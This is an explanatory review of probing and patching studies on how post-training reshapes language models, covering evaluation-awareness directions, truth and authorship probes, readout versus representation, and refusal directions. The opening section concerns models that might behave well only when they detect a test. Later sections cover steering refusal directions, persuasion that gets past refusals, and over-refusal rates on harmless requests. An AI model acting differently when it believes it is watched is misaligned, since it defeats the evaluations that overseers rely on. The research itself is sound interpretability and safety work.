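A model shows evaluation awareness if it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Developers worry about this because a model could behave well only when it detects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this distinction at four stages of OLMo-3: the base model, SFT, DPO and Think (a version trained to reason at length).

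They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each stage and layer, they computed

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big[a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation vector at the last token of prompt $x$. The score of a new prompt is its activation's component along $v$. This works like a refitted probe, because each version of the model gets its own direction.

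At the best layer, the directions for SFT, DPO and Think had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other (less than 4 degrees apart). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model (about 44 and 34 degrees apart). Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the base model already had a related direction. Nearly all of the change in direction happened during SFT.

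The 0.998 agreement among the later versions is a little less remarkable than it sounds, because all of the directions come from the same 16 pairs. If those pairs share some irrelevant feature, every direction will include it. Repeating the method with a second set of pairs would show how precisely it locates the distinction in any one model.

Heidari and colleagues also tested how well the directions separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. The AUROC rose after SFT and then stayed roughly stable. Random directions scored about 0.5, no better than chance, but this control doesn't show what the successful directions detect. Benchmark questions and chat messages also differ in style, topic and length, and a model might get better at separating them by these differences simply because it has just trained on thousands of conversations.

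In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) showed that a probe meant to detect evaluations can rely heavily on prompt format. The probe was trained in the usual way on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice. The probe classified 94.5 percent of these rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the conversational prompts from an evaluation dataset. A second probe, trained on both formats for both classes, misclassified 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests. However, it may have learned to recognise each of the four groups of prompts in its training data.

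Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make surface features an unlikely explanation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) offers some support for probes in general. Its probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when the test prompts were reworded, while one model's own ability to identify evaluations fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. But rewording is a milder test than giving user requests the format of a benchmark, because it may leave other differences between the two sets of prompts. For OLMo-3, the turn in the direction at SFT is therefore better established than any gain in evaluation awareness.

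### What could make the scores rise

The large changes in all three studies came at SFT, which is also when a model gets most of its practice with the chat template. SFT may improve the model's representations, but post-training may instead move existing information to the token that the probe reads, or the base model may handle an unfamiliar template badly.

Both are plausible for the truth probes. Wu and Wei put every statement in a chat template and probed the final template token, which for Qwen2.5 is a newline after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The assistant's answer has to start there, so post-training encourages gathering relevant information at that point much more than pretraining does. Using the same template for both models keeps the text constant but doesn't ensure that they had equal exposure to it in training.

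Two further measurements would help to tell the explanations apart. A probe that reads all tokens would find the information wherever it was, and a plain statement without a template would remove the assistant's advantage. The table shows what each explanation predicts:

| Measurement | Better representation | Information moved | Unfamiliar template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last template token | Gain | Gain | Gain |
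| All tokens, with the template | Gain | Little or no gain | Gain |
| Last token of a plain statement | Gain | No gain, perhaps a loss | Little or no gain |

Wu and Wei built an all-token probe but ran it only on base models. Its results still limit how much relocation can explain. With a million labels, it beat the last-token probe by 0.08 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 in the two largest, so in those two the final template token already held nearly all the information about truth that the all-token probe could find. The 72B base model had an error of about 0.056. Instruct's errors were at least 13 percent lower than the base models', which would be a reduction of about 0.007 for the 72B model. Relocation alone probably can't account for that, although the margin is small and the all-token probe may have missed something. Relocation could explain much more in smaller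 models.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the effect of post-training depends on which token is probed. Laubrock probed six model families for whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On the tokens of the text itself, refitted probes performed about the same after post-training as before. At the last token of the prompt, they did worse after post-training in four of the six families on at least one collection of texts. This is the reverse of the result for truth, so post-training doesn't make all information easier to read at the end of a prompt. It may make what the assistant needs for its answers easier to read there and other information harder.

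*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports that after further training, probes generally became better at telling whether a token was a noun, a verb or an adjective, mostly in the later layers. In some conditions the models had also trained on extra material about concepts, but the gain wasn't specific to that material. A base model presumably already represents parts of speech, so the gain more likely reflects a change in how later layers arrange information than new knowledge.

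Matching the prompts is difficult because no single prompt suits both models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a base Llama model given plain text with its instruction-tuned version given the same wording inside a chat template. Any difference could therefore come from the template but not from the wording. Laubrock gave both versions the same plain prompt, which removes the template but may put the instruction-tuned version at a disadvantage.

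A fairer design would test each model with both prompts. If the assistant's probe were more accurate only with the template, the likely reason would be the assistant's familiarity with that format. If it were also more accurate on plain statements, and an all-token probe showed the same gain, the most natural explanation would be a better representation, although the assistant might still not use it when answering.

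## Information a model holds but does not use in its answer

A model can encode a property that a probe can decode, even if the model doesn't use that property in its answer. Whether the model uses it depends on the readout, the computation that turns what the model represents into its answer. Post-training could therefore improve or worsen a model's answers without changing what a probe finds.

### A two-number example

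Suppose a layer's activations for a statement consist of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first, $h_1$, is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second, $h_2$, is +1 if the statement is long and −1 if it is short. Half of the statements are true, and length is unrelated to truth. The model computes a score from the two numbers and answers "true" if the score is positive.

| Score | Probe AUROC | AUROC of the model's score | Correct answers |
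|---|---|---|---|
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| $-h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| $h_1 + 5$ | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The probe reads $h_1$, so its accuracy is perfect in every row. A model that scores by $h_2$ answers at chance, because its score depends only on the statement's length. If training changed the score from $h_2$ to $h_1$, every answer would be correct, but the accuracy of a fixed or refitted probe would not change. A model that scores by $-h_1$ gets every answer wrong. A model that scores by $h_1 + 5$ gives every true statement a higher score than every false one, but it always answers "true" because even a false statement scores 4.

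To find out which information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes such a test with features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped the answer much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

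### When a threshold hides the answer

A misplaced threshold between "yes" and "no" can make a model look far more ignorant than it is. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output.

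Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. This repaired only the last step of the readout, since a threshold changes nothing inside the model. The base model also answered yes to nearly everything, so post-training had not caused the problem.

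Ravulapalli and Chadha similarly warn that when a probe finds the right answer and the model does not, the model's output scores may still contain that answer. Suppose the correct class, $Z$, is 0 or 1, and a model gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The model always chooses class 0, but its score for class 1 is −1 when $Z$ is 1 and −2 when $Z$ is 0. A probe on the activations may identify the correct class on every error, but anyone could do the same by looking at the score for class 1. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 73.9 percent of the trials that a model got wrong. The information was present in the last layer, but the output scores may have contained it too.

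### Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text

Laubrock used a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average scores of two classes in units of their spread, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Laubrock calculated it from the AUROC:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 0, and 0.76 gives about 1. A negative $d'$ means that the scores put the classes in the wrong order.

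Six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts came from three collections: chat messages by students, segments of local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Each text's score was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the options. Base and post-trained models received the same plain prompt.

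| Collection | Texts | Median $d'$ of probes | The same as AUROC | Average change in the answers' $d'$ after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 300 | 1.35 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Newspaper segments | 103 | 2.66 | 0.97 | −0.42 |
| Textbook summaries | 238 | 3.70 | 0.996 | −0.41 |

The models' answers were far worse than the probes, and many were close to chance or below it. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity ($d'$) in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that started at chance, that drop would lower the AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.405. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so in about 76 percent of pairs it rated the human text as more AI-like than the AI text. A misplaced threshold can't explain this, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores.

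The average decline is better established than the decline in any particular model. With two further wordings of the prompt, the average change was still −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt improved most models, but the post-trained version remained less sensitive than its base model in all five comparisons that Laubrock made. A missing explanation of the task therefore does not fully account for the decline.

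### Locating the change

OLMo 2 and Apertus, an open Swiss model, have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the decline in both models appeared during SFT. Laubrock used three methods to find where in the network the decline arose.

Probe transfer takes a probe trained on one version of a model and applies it unchanged to the other. Across the six model families, probes that read the tokens of the text lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Post-training had therefore changed the activations at the answer position much more than those at the text positions. The comparison is less informative for the textbook summaries, where most of the probes were at the maximum score and could have missed small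 changes.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The layers can work together without an adapter because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights. If the combined model behaves like the checkpoint that supplied the lower layers, the weights responsible for their difference in behavior are probably in those layers.

Activation patching copies activations from one checkpoint into the other at chosen positions of the prompt. Laubrock's prompt put the text first, then the question and a cue for the answer, so Laubrock could copy the activations for the text separately from those for the later tokens. The table shows the answers' $d'$ on the textbook summaries. Both models have 32 layers.

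| Version | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| After SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
| Lower layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |
| SFT model with base activations after the text, at layer 16 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Base model with SFT activations after the text, at layer 16 | −0.42 | −0.61 |

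The stitching results point to weights in the early layers. Patching shows that by the middle of the network, the effect of those weights was in the activations for the question and answer cue. Swapping the text's activations at layer 16 made almost no difference in either model. The two findings are consistent because every layer processes every position, so early layers can change how the question tokens take up information from the text while leaving the text's activations almost unchanged.

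Two results weaken this account. First, some stitched models scored outside the range of their parents. Apertus with eight SFT layers, for example, scored −0.50, well below the full SFT model. Such models may have faults that neither parent has. Second, the text activations did carry part of the difference in the lower layers of Apertus. Copying them from the SFT model into the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22 to 46 percent of the difference. By layer 16, the later tokens already contain information from the text, so swapping the text activations there cannot reveal this contribution.

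### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Every base model's probe reached a $d'$ of 4.54, the highest possible with the 748 pairs of statements.

| Model | Probe after post-training | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
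| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Apertus comes closest to the two-number example. Its base model ranked the statements in the wrong order, although a probe could separate them perfectly. SFT corrected the answers completely. The two Gemma base models are weaker evidence because they assigned most of their probability to words other than "true" and "false".

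Laubrock trained another probe on simple statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false statements above true ones, as one would expect if it detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". This suggests that the base models' answers may have followed the same association. After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the statements correctly.

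Patching showed that SFT changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, as well as the readout. Copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 from the SFT model into the base model transferred 82 percent of the improvement, and the base model's own upper layers then read them correctly. The result was similar (75 percent) when the statement came before the question, so the change in representation did not depend on what the model had to do with the statement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23 percent of the improvement, while copying those after the statement transferred 96 percent by layer 10. The main probe, which read the last token, scored 4.54 before and after SFT in both models and could not have revealed this difference.

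### Training a readout deliberately

To find out why post-training would help with one judgment and harm another, Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The search could have missed unusual phrasings, and it can't show which examples mattered, so Laubrock also varied the training data.

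Each run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added 1,994 judgments of news texts, with either correct or random authorship labels, or with an unrelated question about the topic. The table shows the average $d'$ of the answers over three runs:

| Test texts | No added judgments | Topic question | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News not used in training | −0.30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
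| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbook summaries but made the answers on chat messages worse than chance. Probe results at the text positions barely changed in any condition, and a probe at the answer position decoded the authorship of the chats about as well as before.

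The signs of AI writing in news seem to indicate human writing in chats. A base-model probe trained on news also ranked the chats backwards, with a $d'$ of −0.44. Its scores for individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The 0.68 correlation fell only to 0.63 after controlling for a classifier that used only word frequencies. The new training apparently taught the model to answer using something the base model already represented.

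This is good evidence that a small amount of training can set the direction of a readout. It doesn't explain the decline after OLMo 2's official SFT, because training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

### Is it only the readout?

In these experiments, post-training sometimes changed the representation as well as the readout, and Laubrock does not claim that it changes only the readout. OLMo 2 represented negated statements differently after SFT. In some models, authorship also became harder to decode at the answer position. The largest loss was 0.90 in $d'$, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries.

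Part of the difficulty is separating the representation from the readout. In the two-number example, the representation is $h$ and the readout is the formula applied to it. A network with 32 layers has no such boundary, because each layer uses the activations below it to compute new ones for the layers above. The conclusion holds fairly well for authorship if "representation" means the activations for the text, but it is false for several models if the term includes the activations from which the model produces its answer.

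It is also debatable how much the models "know" about authorship. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the median probe, and an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. A probe on the average of the chats' input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached a $d'$ of 1.48. The probes may therefore show little more than that the model still contains the words of the text. Calling this hidden knowledge of authorship would be an exaggeration, but the answers did fail to use cues that were easy to decode. The negated statements are stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, since a word count can't easily determine whether a city is in a given country.

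The truth judgments are also easier to check because they use public data. Other researchers can't repeat the main authorship tests because the newspaper texts are confidential, the summaries are under copyright, and the students have not yet been asked to agree to publication. The newspaper segments come from only 14 articles, so the results on them are less certain than the number of segments suggests.

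Experiments on other tasks also give mixed support to the readout account. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a post-trained model's late layers still have their effect when they receive the base model's activations. Let $\Delta_B$ be the change in output from replacing the base model's late layers with the post-trained model's when the earlier layers come from the base model, and $\Delta_D$ the same change when the earlier layers come from the post-trained model. If post-training had changed only the late readout, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_D$ should be about equal.

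In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the post-trained late layers raised the log odds of the post-trained model's preferred token over the base model's by an average of 2.44 when they worked on the post-trained model's activations ($\Delta_D$). When they worked on the base model's activations, the average increase was only 0.76 ($\Delta_B$), about 31 percent as large. But on mathematical prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, worked just as well on the base model's activations, with $\Delta_B$ at 3.43 and $\Delta_D$ at 3.28.

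Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned models on narrow tasks, then copied each fine-tuned model's stored activations for the prompt into the original model. This was often enough to transfer habits such as always answering in German, although the model writing the answer kept its original weights. Most of the effect came from a few tokens, especially in the system prompt and chat template. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not transfer this way. The habits that did transfer seem to depend on a changed representation of the prompt, which the original model could already turn into the new behaviour.

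### The earlier view that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms

Copying activations between a base model and its fine-tuned versions goes back to *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024). They studied how Llama-7B, a model from Meta, tracks which object is in which box, and found a circuit of 72 attention heads that reproduced the model's full accuracy of 66 percent. The same heads reproduced 97 percent of the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on conversations, and 88 and 89 percent of the accuracy of two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic.

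The arithmetic models were better at the task, with 82 percent accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues took the output of the heads that fetch the object's name in these models and copied it into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the same level. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

Laubrock's results partly agree with this, since post-training often worked with information already present. However, strengthening the same mechanism should improve answers, whereas post-training made authorship judgments worse on average and reversed the order of Apertus's answers about negated statements. Prakash and colleagues also found that the arithmetic models' circuits had grown to 175 heads, roughly the original circuit plus new components with the same functions. They cautioned that they had studied one task in three fine-tuned models. None of the three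 had gone through preference training.

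## Refusal training and the refusal direction

A refusal direction is the difference between a language model's average activations on harmful requests and its average activations on harmless ones. If $H$ is a set of harmful requests, $S$ a set of harmless ones, and $a(x)$ the activation vector for request $x$ at a chosen layer and token, the direction is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} a(x).$$

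If a model's activations average (2, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction is the difference, (1, 4). A researcher can then score a new request by how far its activations lie along that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) proposed that one such direction governs refusal in chat models. Interventions have shown that the direction has a causal effect, since changing a model's activations along it changes whether the model refuses.

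A single vector, computed from a few hundred prompts, seems to capture a safety behaviour in models much larger than GPT-2 Small, where even a simple grammatical task took about a thousand connections to reproduce well. This looks like a large gain in explainability, but the formula returns a direction for any two sets of prompts, so researchers still need to find out what this one represents and whether it stays the same through training.

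### What post-training keeps and what it changes

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared facts, truth and refusal in the same models. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it examined the base model, a version with SFT only, and Instruct, the developer's fully post-trained version. The SFT versions came from teams other than the developers, so they are not an intermediate stage between base and Instruct.

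To find where a model stores facts, researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into the false one, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The tokens that mattered were mostly the city, the country and the last token.

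The maps for base and Instruct had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements in both model families. For base and SFT it was at least 0.96, except on one set where Mistral's SFT version tended to call false statements true. Part of this agreement arises because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides differences between the weaker locations. Single values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they copied activations between models, those from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, while the reverse often failed, so post-training seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones.

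The truth probe is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. The table shows how accurately two such probes classified statements from Instruct's activations. The refitted probe was trained on Instruct's own activations and the fixed probe on the base model's, in each case using the five sets of statements not being tested.

| Statements | Llama, refitted | Llama, fixed | Mistral, refitted | Mistral, fixed |
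|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The fixed probe lost at most 2.3 percentage points and did better than the refitted one in seven of twelve cases, so the model's representation of truth stayed largely the same. The assistant's familiarity with the chat template may not be the only reason post-training improves truth probes. Du and colleagues used plain statements without the chat template, and refitted probes were still more accurate on Instruct than on the base model in nine of twelve cases, though often by a small margin.

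Refusal behaved differently. The base model's refusal direction had very little similarity to those of the SFT and Instruct versions. Du and colleagues then added each direction to the activations of Llama models that were answering 100 harmless requests, and counted how often the answer began with a refusal:

| Model | Nothing added | Base direction | SFT direction | Instruct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
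| Base | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | – |
| Instruct | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

The base direction had a strong effect on the SFT version but almost none on Instruct. In a second test, with harmful requests, it had almost no effect on either, so transfer from the base model is limited. Du and colleagues report that transfer does work from post-trained models to base models, which suggests that a base model can already turn this signal into a refusal but rarely produces the signal.

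The contrast between refusal and truth may be somewhat exaggerated. The truth directions for all three Llama models came from the same layer and token, whereas Du and colleagues searched every layer and token for the most effective refusal direction. If the search picked different layers or tokens in different models, that alone would lower the similarity between their refusal directions.

### The 2024 account and what came after

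In an influential earlier study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on an artificial language. Every input combined a task with some material, as "design" can be combined with "bicycle" or "bomb", and only certain combinations were unsafe. They then used SFT, DPO or a form of unlearning to teach the model to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token.

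To see whether the model separated the two kinds of input, they compared an input's distance from the average unsafe activation, $\mu_U$, with its distance from the average safe one, $\mu_S$:

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x) - \mu_U\| - \|a(x) - \mu_S\|.$$

The result is positive when an input is closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers, and the gap was wider after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. The changes to the weights were small and affected unsafe inputs far more than safe ones. They also pushed the activations in directions that the original weights hardly used. By one measure, a single direction came to account for 62 percent of the variation among unsafe inputs and 12 percent among safe inputs.

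That resembles a refusal direction, but the task's design made this result likely. Every unsafe input had the same correct answer, so the activations had to converge somewhere before the output. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, but they compared these with pretrained models, so general training in following instructions could have contributed to the clustering.

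Later work suggests that refusal doesn't begin with safety training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three base models already refused between 16 and 48 percent of harmful requests in a public dataset. In each model, it also found a small circuit, with less than 1 percent of the candidate neurons, that on its own refused every harmful test request. The circuit result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the search included no harmless requests. The search rewarded the circuit for refusing harmful requests and the rest of the network for complying with them, so a circuit that refused everything would have scored just as well.

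Yu and colleagues also tracked the circuit in Llama-3-8B through SFT, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring circuits (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either circuit) fell from 0.98 at first to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. But independent searches at a single checkpoint gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.26, or about 41 shared neurons for two circuits of 100. A model therefore contains many circuits that pass the test, and the slow drift may reflect where each search started as much as what training changed.

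### Can the same refusals rest on different geometry?

If the training method determines the refusal direction, that direction describes one training run rather than refusal in general. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models with three methods: SFT, SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers as DPO does but needs no reference model.

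In all three models, the refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from one another. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72 (from about 37 to 44 degrees apart). The components that most affected refusal also differed. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after SFT and a feed-forward block had the largest after reasoning SFT, while after ORPO the effect was spread over many blocks.

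But the nine models did not refuse the same things. The table gives percentages for SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO, in that order:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 47.8 / 45.3 / 21.8 | 44.2 / 38.6 / 3.4 | 35.3 / 36.6 / 18.8 |
| Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | 34.3 / 6.7 / 1.2 | 31.0 / 7.9 / 0.0 | 7.4 / 4.3 / 3.8 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 59.6 / 42.8 / 34.4 | 36.0 / 0.8 / 31.6 | 62.4 / 24.0 / 32.0 |

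No two versions of a model behaved the same on all three tests. Qwen after SFT and Qwen after reasoning SFT behaved similarly on harmful requests, but the first refused 62 percent of the harmless ones and the second 24 percent. Versions with different geometry also behaved differently, so the experiment can't show that identical refusals would have different causes. A better test would compare the directions only on requests that every version refused or every version answered.

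Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method because they matched the data and settings, but the match is incomplete. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. They also don't report repeated training runs with the same method, so it's unclear how far apart the directions from two SFT runs would be by chance.

The distinct direction found after reasoning SFT might be partly a metric artifact. After this training, Gemma and Qwen always wrote out their reasoning before answering. If the direction comes from the end of the prompt, as is usual, these models were about to start reasoning at that point, while the others were about to refuse or comply. The direction might therefore reflect what the model writes next rather than a different way of deciding whether to refuse.

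### Recognising harm and refusing

A model that refuses harmful requests has to both represent a request as harmful and produce a refusal. In a well-trained assistant these nearly always occur together, so a difference of averages mixes them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by examining harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

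One study compared activations at two tokens, the last one of the user's request and the last one of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests that the model would accept were grouped with harmless ones.

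Pushing a harmless request along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so refusal alone can't show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". With a harmless request, a push along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a push along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

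This test is clever because the two directions should have opposite effects, but it leaves open what the refusal direction represents. A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' forum post about the work, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction might work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely.

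The distinction may explain why Du and colleagues found such different directions before and after post-training. Suppose one coordinate of the activations represents harm and another represents an upcoming refusal. In a base model that never refuses, harmful requests average (1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the difference between the averages is (1, 0). After refusal training, harmful requests average (1, 3) and harmless ones still average (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 3). The two directions are 72 degrees apart even though the model represents harm as it did before. Llama's base model refused only 21 percent of the harmful requests in Du and colleagues' test, so its "refusal direction" may have been mostly a direction for harm, or for other differences between the two sets of prompts.

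Other evidence points to a stable representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that this representation barely changed when further training altered which requests a model would accept. A detector based on it caught 75 percent of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to filter unsafe requests, caught 17.8 percent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a broad representation of moral concepts forms during pretraining, and that alignment rotates this representation but preserves it. In OLMo, changing the moral representation altered the model's moral judgements but hardly affected its refusals, which depended on a small feature for harm.

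*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions to make refusals more robust, so the separation between them may not be permanent. A monitor that relies on this separation would need to be checked again after such training.

### Does refused information stay readable?

A probe might still find information that a model withholds after refusal training, which, unlike unlearning, isn't meant to remove information. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this on three chat models with questions they tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given country or occupation. They obtained the models' withheld answers, then trained probes to predict them from the activations for a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation.

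For the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the withheld answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Correlations were lower for the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from the layer that did best on the test data.

Probes trained on the base models often predicted the chat models' withheld answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models. This worked best for countries and often failed for political figures and invented names. Where it worked, post-training had left the representation of the information roughly unchanged, as Du and colleagues found for the representation of truth.

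Calling what these probes recover "knowledge" overstates it. Many of the questions have no reliable answer, and Shrivastava and Holtzman used the models' answers as labels without assuming they were true. A probe could also predict a model's guess about a country's IQ from general information such as the country's wealth, even if the model stores no figure for IQ.

They argue that the models use this information, because the probes' predictions also matched how the models ranked pairs when asked which member had more of some attribute. The rank correlation was above 0.7 for IQ and for the share of women in an occupation. But without an intervention on the activations, this match doesn't show whether the models use the information or only encode it, since the rankings and the probes' predictions might both follow from the same general associations.

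### From a sufficient direction to a mechanism

The strongest claim about refusal, that one direction is the mechanism, doesn't follow from the finding that changing this direction is enough to change the behaviour. Suppose a model rates each request from 0 to 1 for violence, illegality and deception, and refuses if the sum is above 1.5. The ratings are three directions at right angles to one another, and adding 2 to any one of them makes the model refuse every request, even though the rule uses all three.

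More generally, if a model refuses whenever its activations $a$ satisfy $w \cdot a > b$, adding $\alpha d$ to $a$ raises $w \cdot a$ by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$. Any direction $d$ with $w \cdot d > 0$ will therefore cause refusals if $\alpha$ is large enough.

The difference of averages can't reveal how many features are involved either, so finding a single direction this way is no evidence that there is only one. If harmful requests average 0.8 on all three ratings and harmless ones 0.1, the formula gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). This happens to match the rule, so it would predict every refusal correctly, but it wouldn't show that the decision depends on three separate ratings. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if $r$ features separate two classes, the difference of averages recovers only one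 of the $r$ dimensions they span. By the paper's measure, the error is exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$ however much data one collects.

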